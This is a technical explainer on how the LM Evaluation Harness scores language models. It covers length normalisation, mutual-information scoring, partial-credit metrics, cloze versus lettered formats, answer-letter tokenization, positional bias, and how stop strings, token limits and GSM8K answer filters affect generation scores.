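`acc_norm` marks the question right and `acc_bytes` marks it wrong. Dividing by bytes favours the Chinese term only because UTF-8 uses more bytes to store it. Numbers, chemical formulas, brand names and spaces can have a similar effect, since they take one byte per character in text where other characters take two or three.

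So anyone who reimplements `acc_norm` from the description in the post or the paper would get the same result as the harness on an English benchmark, but might not on a Chinese, Hindi or Russian one.

### Does dividing by length help?

Because `acc` compares raw log-likelihoods, it can mark even a perfect model wrong when the correct answer begins with another choice. Suppose the choices include "Paris" and "Paris and Lyon", and the tokens of "Paris" are also the first tokens of the longer choice. The log-likelihood of "Paris and Lyon" is that of "Paris" plus the log-probabilities of the remaining tokens, which can't be positive. The longer choice can therefore never score higher, even if it is correct.

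Most choices don't begin with another choice, but longer ones are still at a disadvantage because each additional token can only lower the total log-likelihood. Dividing the total by the choice's length removes this penalty but can penalize shorter choices instead.

A simple model of log-likelihoods shows how. Suppose that a choice with $n$ characters has

$$\ell = -(c + r\,n)$$

The constant $c$ is a fixed cost for how well the content fits the question, and $r$ is a cost for each character. Take two choices that fit equally well, with $c = 5$ and $r = 0.2$, one of them 5 characters long and the other 20:

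| Length | Log-likelihood | Per character | After adding back 0.2 per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 characters | **−6** | −1.20 | −5 |
| 20 characters | −9 | **−0.45** | −5 |

A fair rule would give a tie. The raw score favours the short choice because the long one incurs the per-character penalty $r$ more times. The average favours the long choice because dividing by length spreads the fixed penalty $c$ over more characters. In this model, raw scores are fair only if $r$ is zero, and averages only if $c$ is zero.

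In real text, the first word of an answer may be hard to predict, while the rest of a name or set phrase is very easy to predict. A long answer with many predictable characters then has a high average log-likelihood per character even if its content is wrong.

Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing each choice's log-likelihood by its length often over-corrects, creating a bias towards longer answers. With or without this division, the size of the bias depends on how the lengths of the choices are distributed.

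Oostermeijer proposes a third rule, Bayesian accuracy. It starts with an explicit prior over answer length, which fixes how probable each length is before the model's scores come in, and computes the posterior probability of each choice. In Bayesian statistics, a posterior is proportional to a prior multiplied by a likelihood:

$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}$$

Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so a correction for length can be an added term instead of a divisor. The simplest such correction, shown in the last column of the table above, adds back a fixed amount per character. This removes any effect that grows in proportion to length, which Oostermeijer calls a linear length effect, but leaves the fixed penalty unchanged.

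Bayesian accuracy had a lower length bias than both `acc`-style and length-normalised scoring across the benchmarks and few-shot settings in the paper. It needs no extra forward passes, so a researcher could apply it to log-likelihoods that the harness has already saved. A low length bias is not enough to make a scoring rule useful, since a rule that picked choices at random would have no length bias.

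In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) therefore judged scoring rules by how informative their scores are. They evaluated 26 models, each with 2 billion parameters, at 11 points during training on tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They looked for scores that rise during training, are well above chance, and rank the models in a stable order from one checkpoint to the next. They then compared pairs of evaluation setups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option did better on these criteria.

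Dividing by characters beat the other normalisation options in 55% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no advantage. It did better mainly because it separated scores more clearly from guessing. This result, from four European languages, is weak support for `acc_norm` as a default.

An average gain can also hide losses on part of a benchmark. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, and split the questions by whether the correct choice was shorter or longer than the others. Length normalisation raised accuracy when the correct choice was shorter and lowered it when the correct choice was longer, and the average gain was small or negative. This is the opposite direction from the simple model above, so it is safer to measure a correction's effect on a given set of models and questions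 than to assume it.

`acc` and `acc_norm` are identical when all the choices have the same length, as with single letters such as "A" and "B", because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. Raw scores are a reasonable default for short answers of similar length, such as the names of materials, but they are hard to defend when the choices range from one word to a full sentence. `acc_norm` is the usual alternative there. A large gap between `acc` and `acc_norm` is a sign that length has affected the result, but it isn't evidence of which one is closer to the truth.

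### Correcting for common phrases

A choice's score depends on how common the phrase is as well as on its length, which helped "a dog" in the animal example. `acc_mutual_info` corrects for this by subtracting the phrase's log-likelihood without the question from its log-likelihood with the question. Since both log-likelihoods fall as the text gets longer, the subtraction also removes much of the length effect.

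In 2021, Holtzman and colleagues gave another argument for this rule, based on what they called surface form competition. A model may spread its probability over several ways of writing the same answer, such as "copper", "Cu" and "the copper one", but the harness scores only one of them. A correct choice with many common synonyms could therefore lose to a wrong choice with only one usual name. Dividing by the unconditional probability is meant to compensate, since the other wordings also lower the choice's probability when there is no question.

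Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that prompts that move more probability onto the listed choices don't always raise accuracy. This weakens the argument that probability lost to synonyms explains most wrong answers, because accuracy should rise if that were the main cause. Their result concerns models from before 2024.

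The subtraction can also introduce errors of its own. A choice that repeats a rare word from the question is very improbable without the question but much less improbable with it, so it gets a high mutual information score even if it is wrong.

Qian and colleagues found mixed results for mutual information when they compared it with character normalisation and no normalisation. On the 2-billion-parameter models, it most often gave the clearest separation from guessing, with a win rate of 66%. However, its scores were the least likely to rise steadily during training, with a win rate of 18%. On three larger models, its win rate for separation from guessing fell to 17%. In the study of image questions, mutual information had the same problem as length normalisation: it helped when the correct choice was shorter and hurt when it was longer.

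OpenAI used mutual information for only three of the GPT-3 benchmarks, ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE. Gao notes that the only reason the GPT-3 paper gives for choosing these three is that performance improved. Choosing each benchmark's scoring rule by its results makes a model look better than a rule fixed in advance would, because some of the gain is likely to be chance.

According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, version 0.4.9 fixed a bug that had affected `acc_mutual_info` values. Scores from earlier releases may therefore be wrong, and anyone who wants to use them should rerun the evaluation.

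Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, found that superficial features of the choices can distort both raw and length-normalised scores, whether the model scores the text of the choices or their letters. Their newer score, Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, also isolates the change in probability that the question causes. It remained stable when they modified the choices.

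### Measures that give partial credit

All of these rules give a question either 1 or 0, which discards most of the information in the log-likelihoods. A model that gives "glass" a slightly higher probability than "copper" gets the same mark as one that gives "copper" almost no probability. The 0.5 code has three metrics that keep more of this information without extra requests.

`logprob` is the log-likelihood of the correct choice, and `bpb` converts it to bits per byte. Both ignore the wrong choices. The Brier score includes them. The harness applies the softmax function to the raw log-likelihoods, so that the probabilities $q_i$ of the choices add up to 1. It then adds up the squared differences from a perfect answer, which would have a probability of 1 for the correct choice and 0 for each of the others:

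$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i (q_i - y_i)^2$$

$y_i$ is 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the rest. The score is 0 if the correct choice has a probability of 1, and 2 if a wrong choice does. With four choices, equal probabilities give 0.75.

Suppose a developer tests a model on the copper question at four points during training. To keep the example simple, the log-likelihoods of the wrong choices stay at −6 for wood, −4 for glass and −7 for rubber, while that of copper rises:

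| Checkpoint | `logprob` of copper | `bpb` (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | `acc` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.0 | 1.92 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 2 | −6.0 | 1.44 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 3 | −4.5 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 4 | −3.0 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 1 |

The graded measures improve at every checkpoint. `acc` stays at 0 for the first three and jumps to 1 at the last, because only then does copper score higher than glass. Between the first and third checkpoints, the probability the model gives the correct answer rises by a factor of 33, but `acc` doesn't change.

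This matters most for small or partly trained models, whose accuracy is often close to chance. On 1,000 questions with four choices each, guessing gives 25% accuracy with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a real improvement of one point is hard to tell from noise. Biderman and colleagues point out that log-likelihood scores can rank weak models and base models even when they can't yet write a usable answer, and that the Brier score gives smoother measurements than accuracy.

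Qian and colleagues tested how much partial credit helps. Their preferred measure, answer probability, is the exponential of the correct choice's score, either raw ($e^{\text{logprob}}$) or normalised. On the 2-billion-parameter models, it won 93% of its comparisons with other metrics, while accuracy won 6%.

The best setups used answer probability with the log-probability $\ell$ divided by the number of characters $C$, which gives $e^{\ell/C}$ for each question. When every character takes one byte, this equals $2^{-\text{bpb}}$, so for a single question it can be calculated from the harness's `bpb`, and vice versa. Averages over a benchmark can still differ, because a very improbable correct answer affects `bpb` more than it affects answer probability.

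The choice of measure can affect decisions about training. Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data. One setup used accuracy without normalisation, and the other used answer probability normalised by character count. The two setups ranked the models in largely opposite orders. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 web collection came first under the accuracy setup and last under the other. The setups also differed in their prompt format and in how they combined the tasks, so the difference in rankings can't be attributed to the measure alone.

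The advantage of partial credit shrinks as models improve. On intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B, answer probability won 63% of its comparisons and accuracy won 37%. Accuracy was slightly better at showing steady progress, with a win rate of 53% against 44% for answer probability. Qian and colleagues consider these differences only suggestive because they had just three larger models.

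Graded measures also have biases. If a model gets better at predicting text in general, the log-likelihoods of all four choices may rise by the same amount. `logprob` and `bpb` then improve, although the model is no better at telling copper from glass. The Brier score stays the same in this case, because softmax depends only on the differences between log-likelihoods. But the harness computes the Brier score from raw log-likelihoods, so it has the same bias towards short choices as `acc`.

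## Does it matter whether the model scores the letter or the answer text?

The scoring rules in the previous section mostly compare the texts of the choices. Many benchmarks instead list the choices in the prompt and have the model pick a letter. MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam-style questions from 57 subjects, is the best known of these benchmarks. Changing the format of the same questions can change a model's score by more than 20 percentage points, raising it for some models and lowering it for others.

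### One question in three formats

As described earlier, the cloze prompt for the copper question leaves out the choices, and the harness scores " wood", " glass", " copper" and " rubber" as continuations:

```
Question: Which of these materials conducts electricity best?
Answer:
```

In the lettered format, the prompt lists the choices. This is the layout that Biderman and colleagues print for version 0.4.2:

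```
Which of these materials conducts electricity best?
A. wood
B. glass
C. copper
D. rubber
Answer:
```

The continuations are now " A", " B", " C" and " D".

The hybrid format uses the same prompt as the lettered one, but the harness again scores the four answer texts rather than the letters. In the task file, the two formats differ only in the `doc_to_choice` line.

A single model can do well in one format and badly in another. In this invented example, bold type marks the highest log-likelihood in each column:

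| Choice | Cloze (scores the text) | Lettered (scores the letter) | Hybrid (scores the text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. wood | −6.2 | **−1.5** | −2.6 |
| B. glass | −5.9 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| C. copper | **−1.4** | −1.7 | **−0.9** |
| D. rubber | −7.0 | −1.9 | −2.5 |

The model associates copper with conducting electricity. It also predicts that a letter will come next, giving the four letters a combined probability of about 0.76. But it doesn't connect copper to the letter C, so it gets the question wrong in the lettered format. If it gave " A" the highest probability on every question, its accuracy would be the share of questions whose correct answer is A, or about 25%.

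### What each format demands of the model

In the cloze format, the prompt doesn't list the choices. This makes the copper question incomplete, because "these materials" refers to nothing, so silver, which conducts better than copper, would be a reasonable answer. An answer like "none of the above" makes no sense without the list.

Answering with a letter takes more steps, because the model has to compare the choices, pick one, and match it to its letter. But seeing the choices also helps, since the model can rule out any that are obviously wrong.

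The hybrid format shows the model the alternatives without requiring it to produce a label, but the length and wording of each choice affect the score again. The prompt also contains all four answer texts, which can raise the probability of each, because language models tend to repeat text they have just seen.

### Five models on the same questions

Biderman and colleagues compared the formats by running five base models from 2022 and 2023 on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, the harder half of ARC. They used version 0.4.2, put no solved examples in the prompts and scored plain `acc`. The table gives accuracy in percent with 95% confidence intervals:

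| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, lettered | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 ± 2.8 | 26.6 ± 2.5 | 27.6 ± 0.7 | 24.5 ± 0.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 ± 2.8 | 25.9 ± 2.5 | 29.1 ± 0.8 | 25.4 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 ± 2.8 | 42.8 ± 2.8 | 39.8 ± 0.8 | 41.3 ± 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 ± 2.9 | 72.4 ± 2.6 | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 58.6 ± 0.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 ± 2.8 | 81.3 ± 2.2 | 59.7 ± 0.8 | 67.1 ± 0.7 |

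In the lettered format, the scores of GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B are indistinguishable from guessing. The gap between formats is even larger on ARC-Easy, where GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in the cloze format, as reported earlier, but only 26.5% in the lettered one. Biderman and colleagues read some of the model's output and found that it wasn't following the task or the output format. Size doesn't explain this, since GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion parameters and Mistral-7B only about 7 billion.

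The order of the models hardly depends on the format. Only GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B swap places, on ARC-Challenge, and the difference between them is within the margin of error. But the gaps between models change a great deal. Mistral-7B is 12 points ahead of GPT-NeoX-20B in the cloze format and 46 points ahead in the lettered one. Comparing scores from different formats can even put the weaker model ahead. Mistral-7B's lettered score is 16 points above the cloze score of Mixtral-8x7B, which is the stronger model in every column.

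On MMLU, the two weakest models scored 3 to 4 points higher with the hybrid format than with the lettered format, while Mistral-7B scored 10 points lower. The experiment has no cloze scores for MMLU, so it doesn't show whether GPT-NeoX-20B lacked the knowledge or did worse because the prompt listed the choices. The harness used the hybrid format for MMLU before version 0.4.0, which is one reason people disputed the MMLU scores on a public leaderboard in 2023.

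Each of these formats is unfair to at least one of the five models. The cloze format understates how well Mistral-7B can do when the choices are in the prompt, and the lettered format fails to show GPT-NeoX-20B's knowledge. Running each model in its best format wouldn't solve this, because the scores would then come from different tasks.

The wrong format can also mislead a model's developers. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile, its own collection of text. The developers could see that the training had worked because OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had introduced the cloze format for ARC and others had adopted it. Biderman and colleagues write that if that paper had introduced the lettered format instead, models trained on the Pile would have looked extremely weak. The team might then have concluded that the dataset was garbage and wasted many hours of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

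### The space before the letter

Two evaluations that both use the lettered format can still score different tokens for the same letter. In Llama 3.1's tokenizer, "D" is token 35 and " D", with a space in front, is token 423. The evaluator looks up the probability of " D" if the prompt ends in "Answer:", and of "D" if the prompt ends in "Answer: ", which already includes the space.

Published research is split on whether to score the letter with or without a leading space, and there is a case for each. The letter without a space is the same token as the label in the list of choices, so the model could match the two. However, the tokenizer normally produces the letter with a space after "Answer:", as with " copper" earlier.

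*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) tested 15 models on MMLU and five other benchmarks. Scoring the space before the letter together with the letter, rather than the letter alone, gave higher accuracy in 89 of the 90 combinations of model and benchmark, and the same accuracy in the other. Many of the gains were small. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5% to 63.9%, but Mistral 7B rose only from 60.2% to 60.3%, which was not statistically significant.

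Small gains changed which model came first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% when the space was scored separately from the letter, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% when the two were scored together.

The largest gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The text of the paper attributes this gain to HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, but the full results show a gain of only 1.3 points there.

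Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also varied the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. The advantage persisted with five solved examples in the prompt, in all five other languages they tried, and when they put a space before each letter in the list so that the labels matched the scored tokens. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the difference shrank to half a point and was no longer significant. With numbers as labels there was no difference, because this tokenizer always splits " 1" into a space and a digit.

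Scoring the letter with its space also improved calibration for most models. A model is well calibrated if, when it is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU fell from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, however, the gap grew from 3.9 to 4.9 points.

By default, the harness scores the answer letter together with the space before it, which is the better convention. The LM Evaluation Harness configuration reference gives a single space as the default value of `target_delimiter`, the string between the prompt and the answer, so on a lettered task the harness scores " C" after "Answer:".

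According to the LM Evaluation Harness' *Chat Templates* page, the option `--apply_chat_template` wraps the prompt in the markers that a chat model expects and changes the delimiter from its default to an empty string. The harness then scores "C" immediately after the marker that opens the model's turn.

This differs slightly from the arrangement that did worse in the experiment. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put "Answer:" inside the model's turn, so a space before the letter was natural. In the harness, "Answer:" stays in the user's turn and the reply starts with the letter. Their result doesn't settle which token is better in that position, but it is a good reason to check which one a run scored.

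### Do models prefer certain letters?

A model can also favour a letter, such as A, regardless of the text next to it. Researchers detect this by reordering the choices, since a model that responds only to the content of the choices should keep choosing the same text.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports this test on 41 open-weight checkpoints and 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten choices per question. The test asked each question once for every rotation of its choices, so each text appeared once next to each letter. The letter with the highest probability counted as the answer, as in a lettered harness task.

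They separate two things that earlier bias scores had mixed together. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen text changes with the order. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. It is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. Multiplying the two gives the unevenness of all the answers:

$$\text{overall unevenness} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

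If a model picks "copper" in all four rotations, its answers land exactly once on each of A, B, C and D. Questions with a stable answer therefore spread evenly across the letters, and only questions whose answer changes between rotations can contribute to a preference for one letter.

Two models can have the same overall unevenness for different reasons. In this invented example with four choices, the answers that don't fall on A are split equally between B, C and D:

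| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 60% | 20% |
| Share of A among answers to flipping questions | 35% | 55% |
| Positional skew | 0.058 | 0.173 |
| Share of A among all answers | 31% | 31% |
| Overall unevenness | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Model X has only a slight bias towards A but changes its answer on most questions. Model Y has a strong bias towards A, which affects its answers to a fifth of them.

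Across the checkpoints and benchmarks, more accurate models flipped much less (the rank correlation was −0.95). This is partly because a question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its rotations, which means a model with 90% accuracy on four-choice questions can flip on at most 40% of them. But the pattern also held where this limit had no effect. Flips were most common when the model's two leading choices had similar probabilities, which suggests that order matters most when the model is unsure. The skew followed the model's general preference for certain letters.

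Ok and colleagues compared two kinds of remedy. One estimates how much the model favours each letter and divides the letter's probability by that amount. The other runs each question twice, with the options in the given order and then in reverse, and multiplies each answer text's two probabilities. Both roughly halved how much accuracy depended on the correct answer's position.

Reversing the order removed about a third of the flips in individual answers, while dividing by the letter preference removed almost none. With reversal, two models also changed places in the ranking less often. But on some of the questions it stabilised, the model kept giving the same wrong answer, so a low flip rate does not mean the answers are accurate.

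The harness's lettered template lists the choices in the dataset's order, so an ordinary run doesn't measure the flip rate. Accuracy can also stay stable while answers flip, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues shuffled the choices in five random ways, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU stayed between 62.9% and 64.0%, but its answers to individual questions may have changed much more. The cloze format avoids the problem because it has neither letters nor an order.

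### Which format suits a base model?

During training, developers often use benchmark scores to compare datasets or to check that a model is still improving. Qian and colleagues (see the previous section) used the harness to find which format gives the most informative scores for these purposes. Their cloze and lettered formats match the ones above, but their hybrid format puts a dash before each choice instead of a letter.

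Their three criteria for informative scores have these definitions:

- Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score. It is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before.
- Non-randomness is the distance between the best final score and chance, divided by the noise. The noise is how much a model's score varies over its last five checkpoints. A best score of 40%, a chance level of 25% and noise of 1 point give a value of 15.
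- Ranking consistency measures how well the order of the models at one checkpoint agrees with the order at the next.

For the 2-billion-parameter models, the cloze format won 76% of its comparisons with other formats, and the lettered format won 20%. The lettered format won only 2% on monotonicity. Qian and colleagues think this is because small models haven't learned the multiple-choice format, which agrees with what Biderman and colleagues saw in GPT-NeoX-20B. If a model can't use the letters, its score stays near 25% however much it learns about the subject.

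On OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B, the contest was closer:

| Format and measure | 2-billion-parameter models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze, all measures | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered, all measures | 20% | 38% |
| Lettered, monotonicity | 2% | 30% |
| Lettered, ranking consistency | 33% | 71% |

The hybrid format was available only for the Norwegian tasks, where it was the best format for the larger models. The full format comparison covers only Finnish and Norwegian and includes only three larger models, so the cloze result for small models is much better supported than any conclusion about when to switch formats.

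Qian and colleagues recommend the cloze format for small models early in training, along with five solved examples and several differently worded prompts per task. Prompts with solved examples beat prompts without them in 70% of comparisons. The researchers advise testing the choice of format again as models grow, since lettered and hybrid tasks become more useful.

Taking the best score among several prompts made the results look further from chance, but part of that gain would appear even if the model were guessing, because the highest of several noisy scores exceeds their average. At the first checkpoint, the highest accuracy was already 3 points above the mean. Averaging the scores across prompts gave a steadier picture of progress.

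These criteria favor scores that are informative about training, which is a narrower goal than measuring ability correctly. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a setup could do well on all three measures while testing only a narrow skill. For a base model whose abilities are unknown, it makes sense to run both the cloze and lettered formats. If the cloze score is well above chance and the lettered score is near 25%, the lettered score mostly reflects trouble with the format.

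### Switching formats from the command line

When a user selects a format in version 0.5, as in `arc_easy@cloze`, the harness builds the prompt from three fields that identify the question, the choices and the correct answer. The LM Evaluation Harness' *Prompt Formats* page lists four built-in formats:

| Format | What the prompt contains | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| `mcqa` | The question and the lettered choices | Scores each letter |
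| `cloze` | The question only | Scores the text of each choice |
| `generate` | Instructions, the question and the lettered choices | Writes a reply that ends with a letter |
| `cot` | Instructions to reason step by step, and the question | Writes its reasoning and a final answer |

The last two change the output type to `generate_until`.

Users can adjust a format without writing a template. They can add an instruction, replace "Answer:" with other words, or label the choices with numbers or Roman numerals. A task file can also define several formats. If the user doesn't name one, the harness uses the first one in the file, so the task name alone may not identify which format produced a score.

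The built-in `mcqa` prompt starts with "Question:", while the lettered prompt that Biderman and colleagues used for ARC does not. Small prompt changes can matter, so the two prompts may produce slightly different scores.

The harness has no built-in hybrid format, but a user could create one by accident. The LM Evaluation Harness migration guide shows a handwritten task for version 0.4 and presents it as equivalent to `mcqa`. The task's prompt lists the choices with letters and its target is a letter, but its `doc_to_choice` line points to the answer texts, as in a hybrid task. For a lettered task, `doc_to_choice` has to contain the letters.

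## How does it grade text that the model writes?

With the `generate_until` output type, the model writes its own answer, whereas in the tasks described so far it only gave a probability to text the harness supplied. The model can show its working first, so the harness has to find the answer in the text. A correct answer can score zero because it has an unexpected form or because the text ended too early.

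### What a generation request contains

A `generate_until` request contains a prompt and generation settings. The model writes until it produces its end marker or a stop string, or reaches the token limit. The harness then filters and grades the text.

If neither the task file nor the user sets a value, the harness uses a default:

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `num_fewshot` | 0 | How many solved examples the model sees |
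| `--apply_chat_template` | off | Whether the prompt has the markers that a chat model expects |
| `do_sample`, `temperature` | greedy decoding | How the software picks each token |
| `until` | a blank line | Which strings end the text |
| `max_gen_toks` | 256 tokens | How long the text can get |
| `repeats` | 1 | How many responses the model writes per question |
| `filter_list` | no filter | Which part of the text the harness grades |

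The defaults for decoding, `until`, and `max_gen_toks` are those of the 0.4 series in 2025, and the other defaults match the 0.5 documentation. Every setting except `repeats` can change the score of a greedy run. Repeating a greedy run should produce the same text.

The documentation is inconsistent about the default metric. The *Your First Task* page says the harness applies exact match to generation tasks automatically, while the scoring page says contributors must name a metric. Naming one in the task file avoids relying on a default.

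### The GSM8K task file

The school mathematics benchmark GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the harness's task file that a user adapted for another dataset. The listing below follows that copy, with GSM8K's own dataset, the second filter and two clean-up patterns put back:

```yaml
task: gsm8k
output_type: generate_until
dataset_path: gsm8k
dataset_name: main
fewshot_split: train
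test_split: test
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_target: "{{answer}}"
num_fewshot: 5
generation_kwargs:
  until: ["Question:"]     # plus two end markers
  do_sample: false
  temperature: 0
repeats: 1
filter_list:
  - name: strict-match         # needs the four hash signs
    filter:
      - function: regex
        regex_pattern: '#### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)'
      - function: take_first
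  - name: flexible-extract     # takes the last number it finds
    filter:
      - function: regex
        group_select: -1
        regex_pattern: '(-?[$0-9.,]{2,})|(-?[0-9]+)'
      - function: take_first
metric_list:
  - metric: exact_match
    ignore_case: true
    ignore_punctuation: false
    regexes_to_ignore: [',', '\$', '(?s).*#### ', '\.$']
metadata:
  version: 3
```

Take an invented problem: Mia buys 3 notebooks at 4 dollars each and a pen for 6 dollars, and the question is how many dollars she pays. In GSM8K's layout, the `answer` field holds a worked solution, with the result on a last line after four hash signs:

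```
The notebooks cost 3 * 4 = 12 dollars.
Mia pays 12 + 6 = 18 dollars.
#### 18
```

The five solved examples in the prompt end the same way. The prompt contains no instruction to write the hash signs, so the model has to infer the convention from the examples.

Before comparing two strings, the metric deletes everything that matches a pattern in `regexes_to_ignore`. The pattern `(?s).*#### ` removes all text up to and including the hash signs, which reduces the reference to "18". The others remove commas, dollar signs and a final full stop. The extracted answer must then match the reference exactly, except for capitalization, so "18.00" scores zero.

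### The chat template

A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's replies. Developers train instruction-tuned models with these markers, but the harness leaves them out by default and gives the model plain text to continue. When the template is on, the harness formats each solved example as a user message followed by a model reply, according to LM Evaluation Harness' *entry points* page. The person running the evaluation can instead put all the examples into a single message, and can also add a system instruction.

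With a chat template, a chat model tends to answer as it would in a conversation, with an introduction, formatting and a closing sentence. A task author can steer the answer with `gen_prefix`, a string that the harness places at the start of the model's reply. If the prefix is "The answer is", the model only has to continue the sentence.

Version 0.4.6, from November 2024, changed the delimiter between prompt and answer when the template is on. The release notes list this as a backwards-incompatible change that mainly affects multiple-choice tasks, where the space before the answer letter matters.

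### Where the text stops

After five examples and its own answer, a base model will most likely write another question. Because "Question:" is a stop string, the backend discards it and anything after it.

A badly chosen stop string can cut off good answers. The sample GSM8K-style task on the LM Evaluation Harness tutorial page stops generation at a blank line. That suits a base model that imitates compact examples, but a chat model often puts a blank line after its first sentence, so the rest of its answer would be lost.

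An older version of the harness's GSM8K task stopped the model's output at the first colon, so a response that began "Let's solve this step by step:" ended before the first step. Hugging Face used this version for its public leaderboard. When a user asked about the colon in 2024, the company replied that it had kept the original design, good and bad, so that anyone could reproduce its scores. The harness had already removed this stopping rule, but Hugging Face could not rerun more than 6,000 models at once.

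DROP, a reading test with many numerical answers, went wrong in a similar way. Hugging Face added it to the leaderboard in late 2023, using harness code from before version 0.4.0, and most models scored below 10 out of 100. Its analysis that December found two faults:

- The task stopped at a full stop. A model that was about to write "12.25" returned "12".
- The code that standardised numbers split the text at spaces but not at line breaks. If a model wrote "10", a line break and then the start of a new passage, the code did not recognise the 10 as a number, and the correct answer failed to match.

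Stopping at a line break would have avoided both faults but would have meant generating many of the answers again. Hugging Face instead removed DROP from the leaderboard.

Version 0.4.0 also had a more general bug in how it handled stop strings. According to the January 2024 release notes for 0.4.1, the bug sometimes ended generations too early on the Hugging Face backend. It could affect any `generate_until` task, so generation scores from 0.4.0 are unreliable even where the task file was correct.

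### What the token limit does to a score

A token limit can have the same effect as a bad stop string. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the GSM8K test set and changed only the limit. He used his own scoring code, not the harness:

| Token limit | Accuracy | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
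| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With the harness's default limit of 256 tokens, the model appears to solve half the problems, though it can solve over 90% of them. Raising the limit further, from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, changed only seven final answers and increased the average response from 290 to 293 tokens. A generous limit therefore adds little computation for a model that stops on its own.

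The right token limit depends on the model and the prompt. *GIST* (2026) allowed small Qwen3 models at most 256 new tokens on a GSM8K task in the harness, but used eight solved examples and no chat template, which encourages short answers. In a test with five examples, Llama-3-8B used an average of 116 tokens on GSM8K, less than half of what Qwen3-8B used in Verma's experiment. Verma recommends raising the limit on a small sample of questions until almost no responses hit it, and publishing the share that still do.

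### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a long working section, close it with a special marker and then give the answer. The working can contain dozens of numbers and several abandoned answers, and a filter might extract one of these by mistake.

In July 2025 the harness's developers added an option called `think_end_token` that removes the model's reasoning from its output. The user specifies the marker that ends the reasoning, and the backend deletes everything up to it, so the filters run only on the final answer.

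The stop strings and the token limit still apply to the whole output, including the reasoning. If "Question:" is a stop string and the model writes it while restating the problem, generation ends there. If the model reaches the token limit while reasoning, it never writes an answer. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with a total limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all of them in every response, and accuracy was 8.4%.

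The accuracy wasn't zero even though no response reached an answer, presumably because the extraction code sometimes found the right number in the unfinished working. The same can happen in the harness. If a response has no closing marker, `think_end_token` removes nothing and the filters receive the reasoning itself. A reasoning model's low score may therefore reflect the limit, and part of the score may be luck. Verma advises counting reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately.

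### Strict and flexible extraction

The GSM8K file has two filter pipelines, and both run on the same responses. The results table shows a separate score for each.

The `strict-match` filter takes the first number that follows four hash signs and a space. The `flexible-extract` filter ignores the hash signs. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), citing the harness's code at a specific commit, reports that this filter takes the last match of a pattern that accepts either a single digit or a longer string made up of digits, periods, commas and dollar signs. If a filter finds no match, it returns the string "[invalid]", which never equals the reference.

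Here is how the two filters treat some possible responses to the notebook problem:

| End of the response | `strict-match` extracts | Mark | `flexible-extract` extracts | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `#### 18` | `18` | 1 | `18` | 1 |
| `Mia pays $18.` | `[invalid]` | 0 | `$18.` | 1 |
| `#### $18` | `[invalid]` | 0 | `$18` | 1 |
| `#### 18`, then `Confidence: 95%` | `18` | 1 | `95` | 0 |
| `She pays 18, so she gets 2 back from 20.` | `[invalid]` | 0 | `20.` | 0 |
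| `#### 18.00` | `18.00` | 0 | `18.00` | 0 |

All six responses are correct. A person would mark every one of them right, but `strict-match` accepts only two and `flexible-extract` only three.

The flexible pattern can match text that contains no digits. If a response ends in an ellipsis, the pattern matches the three dots and the filter returns them as the answer.

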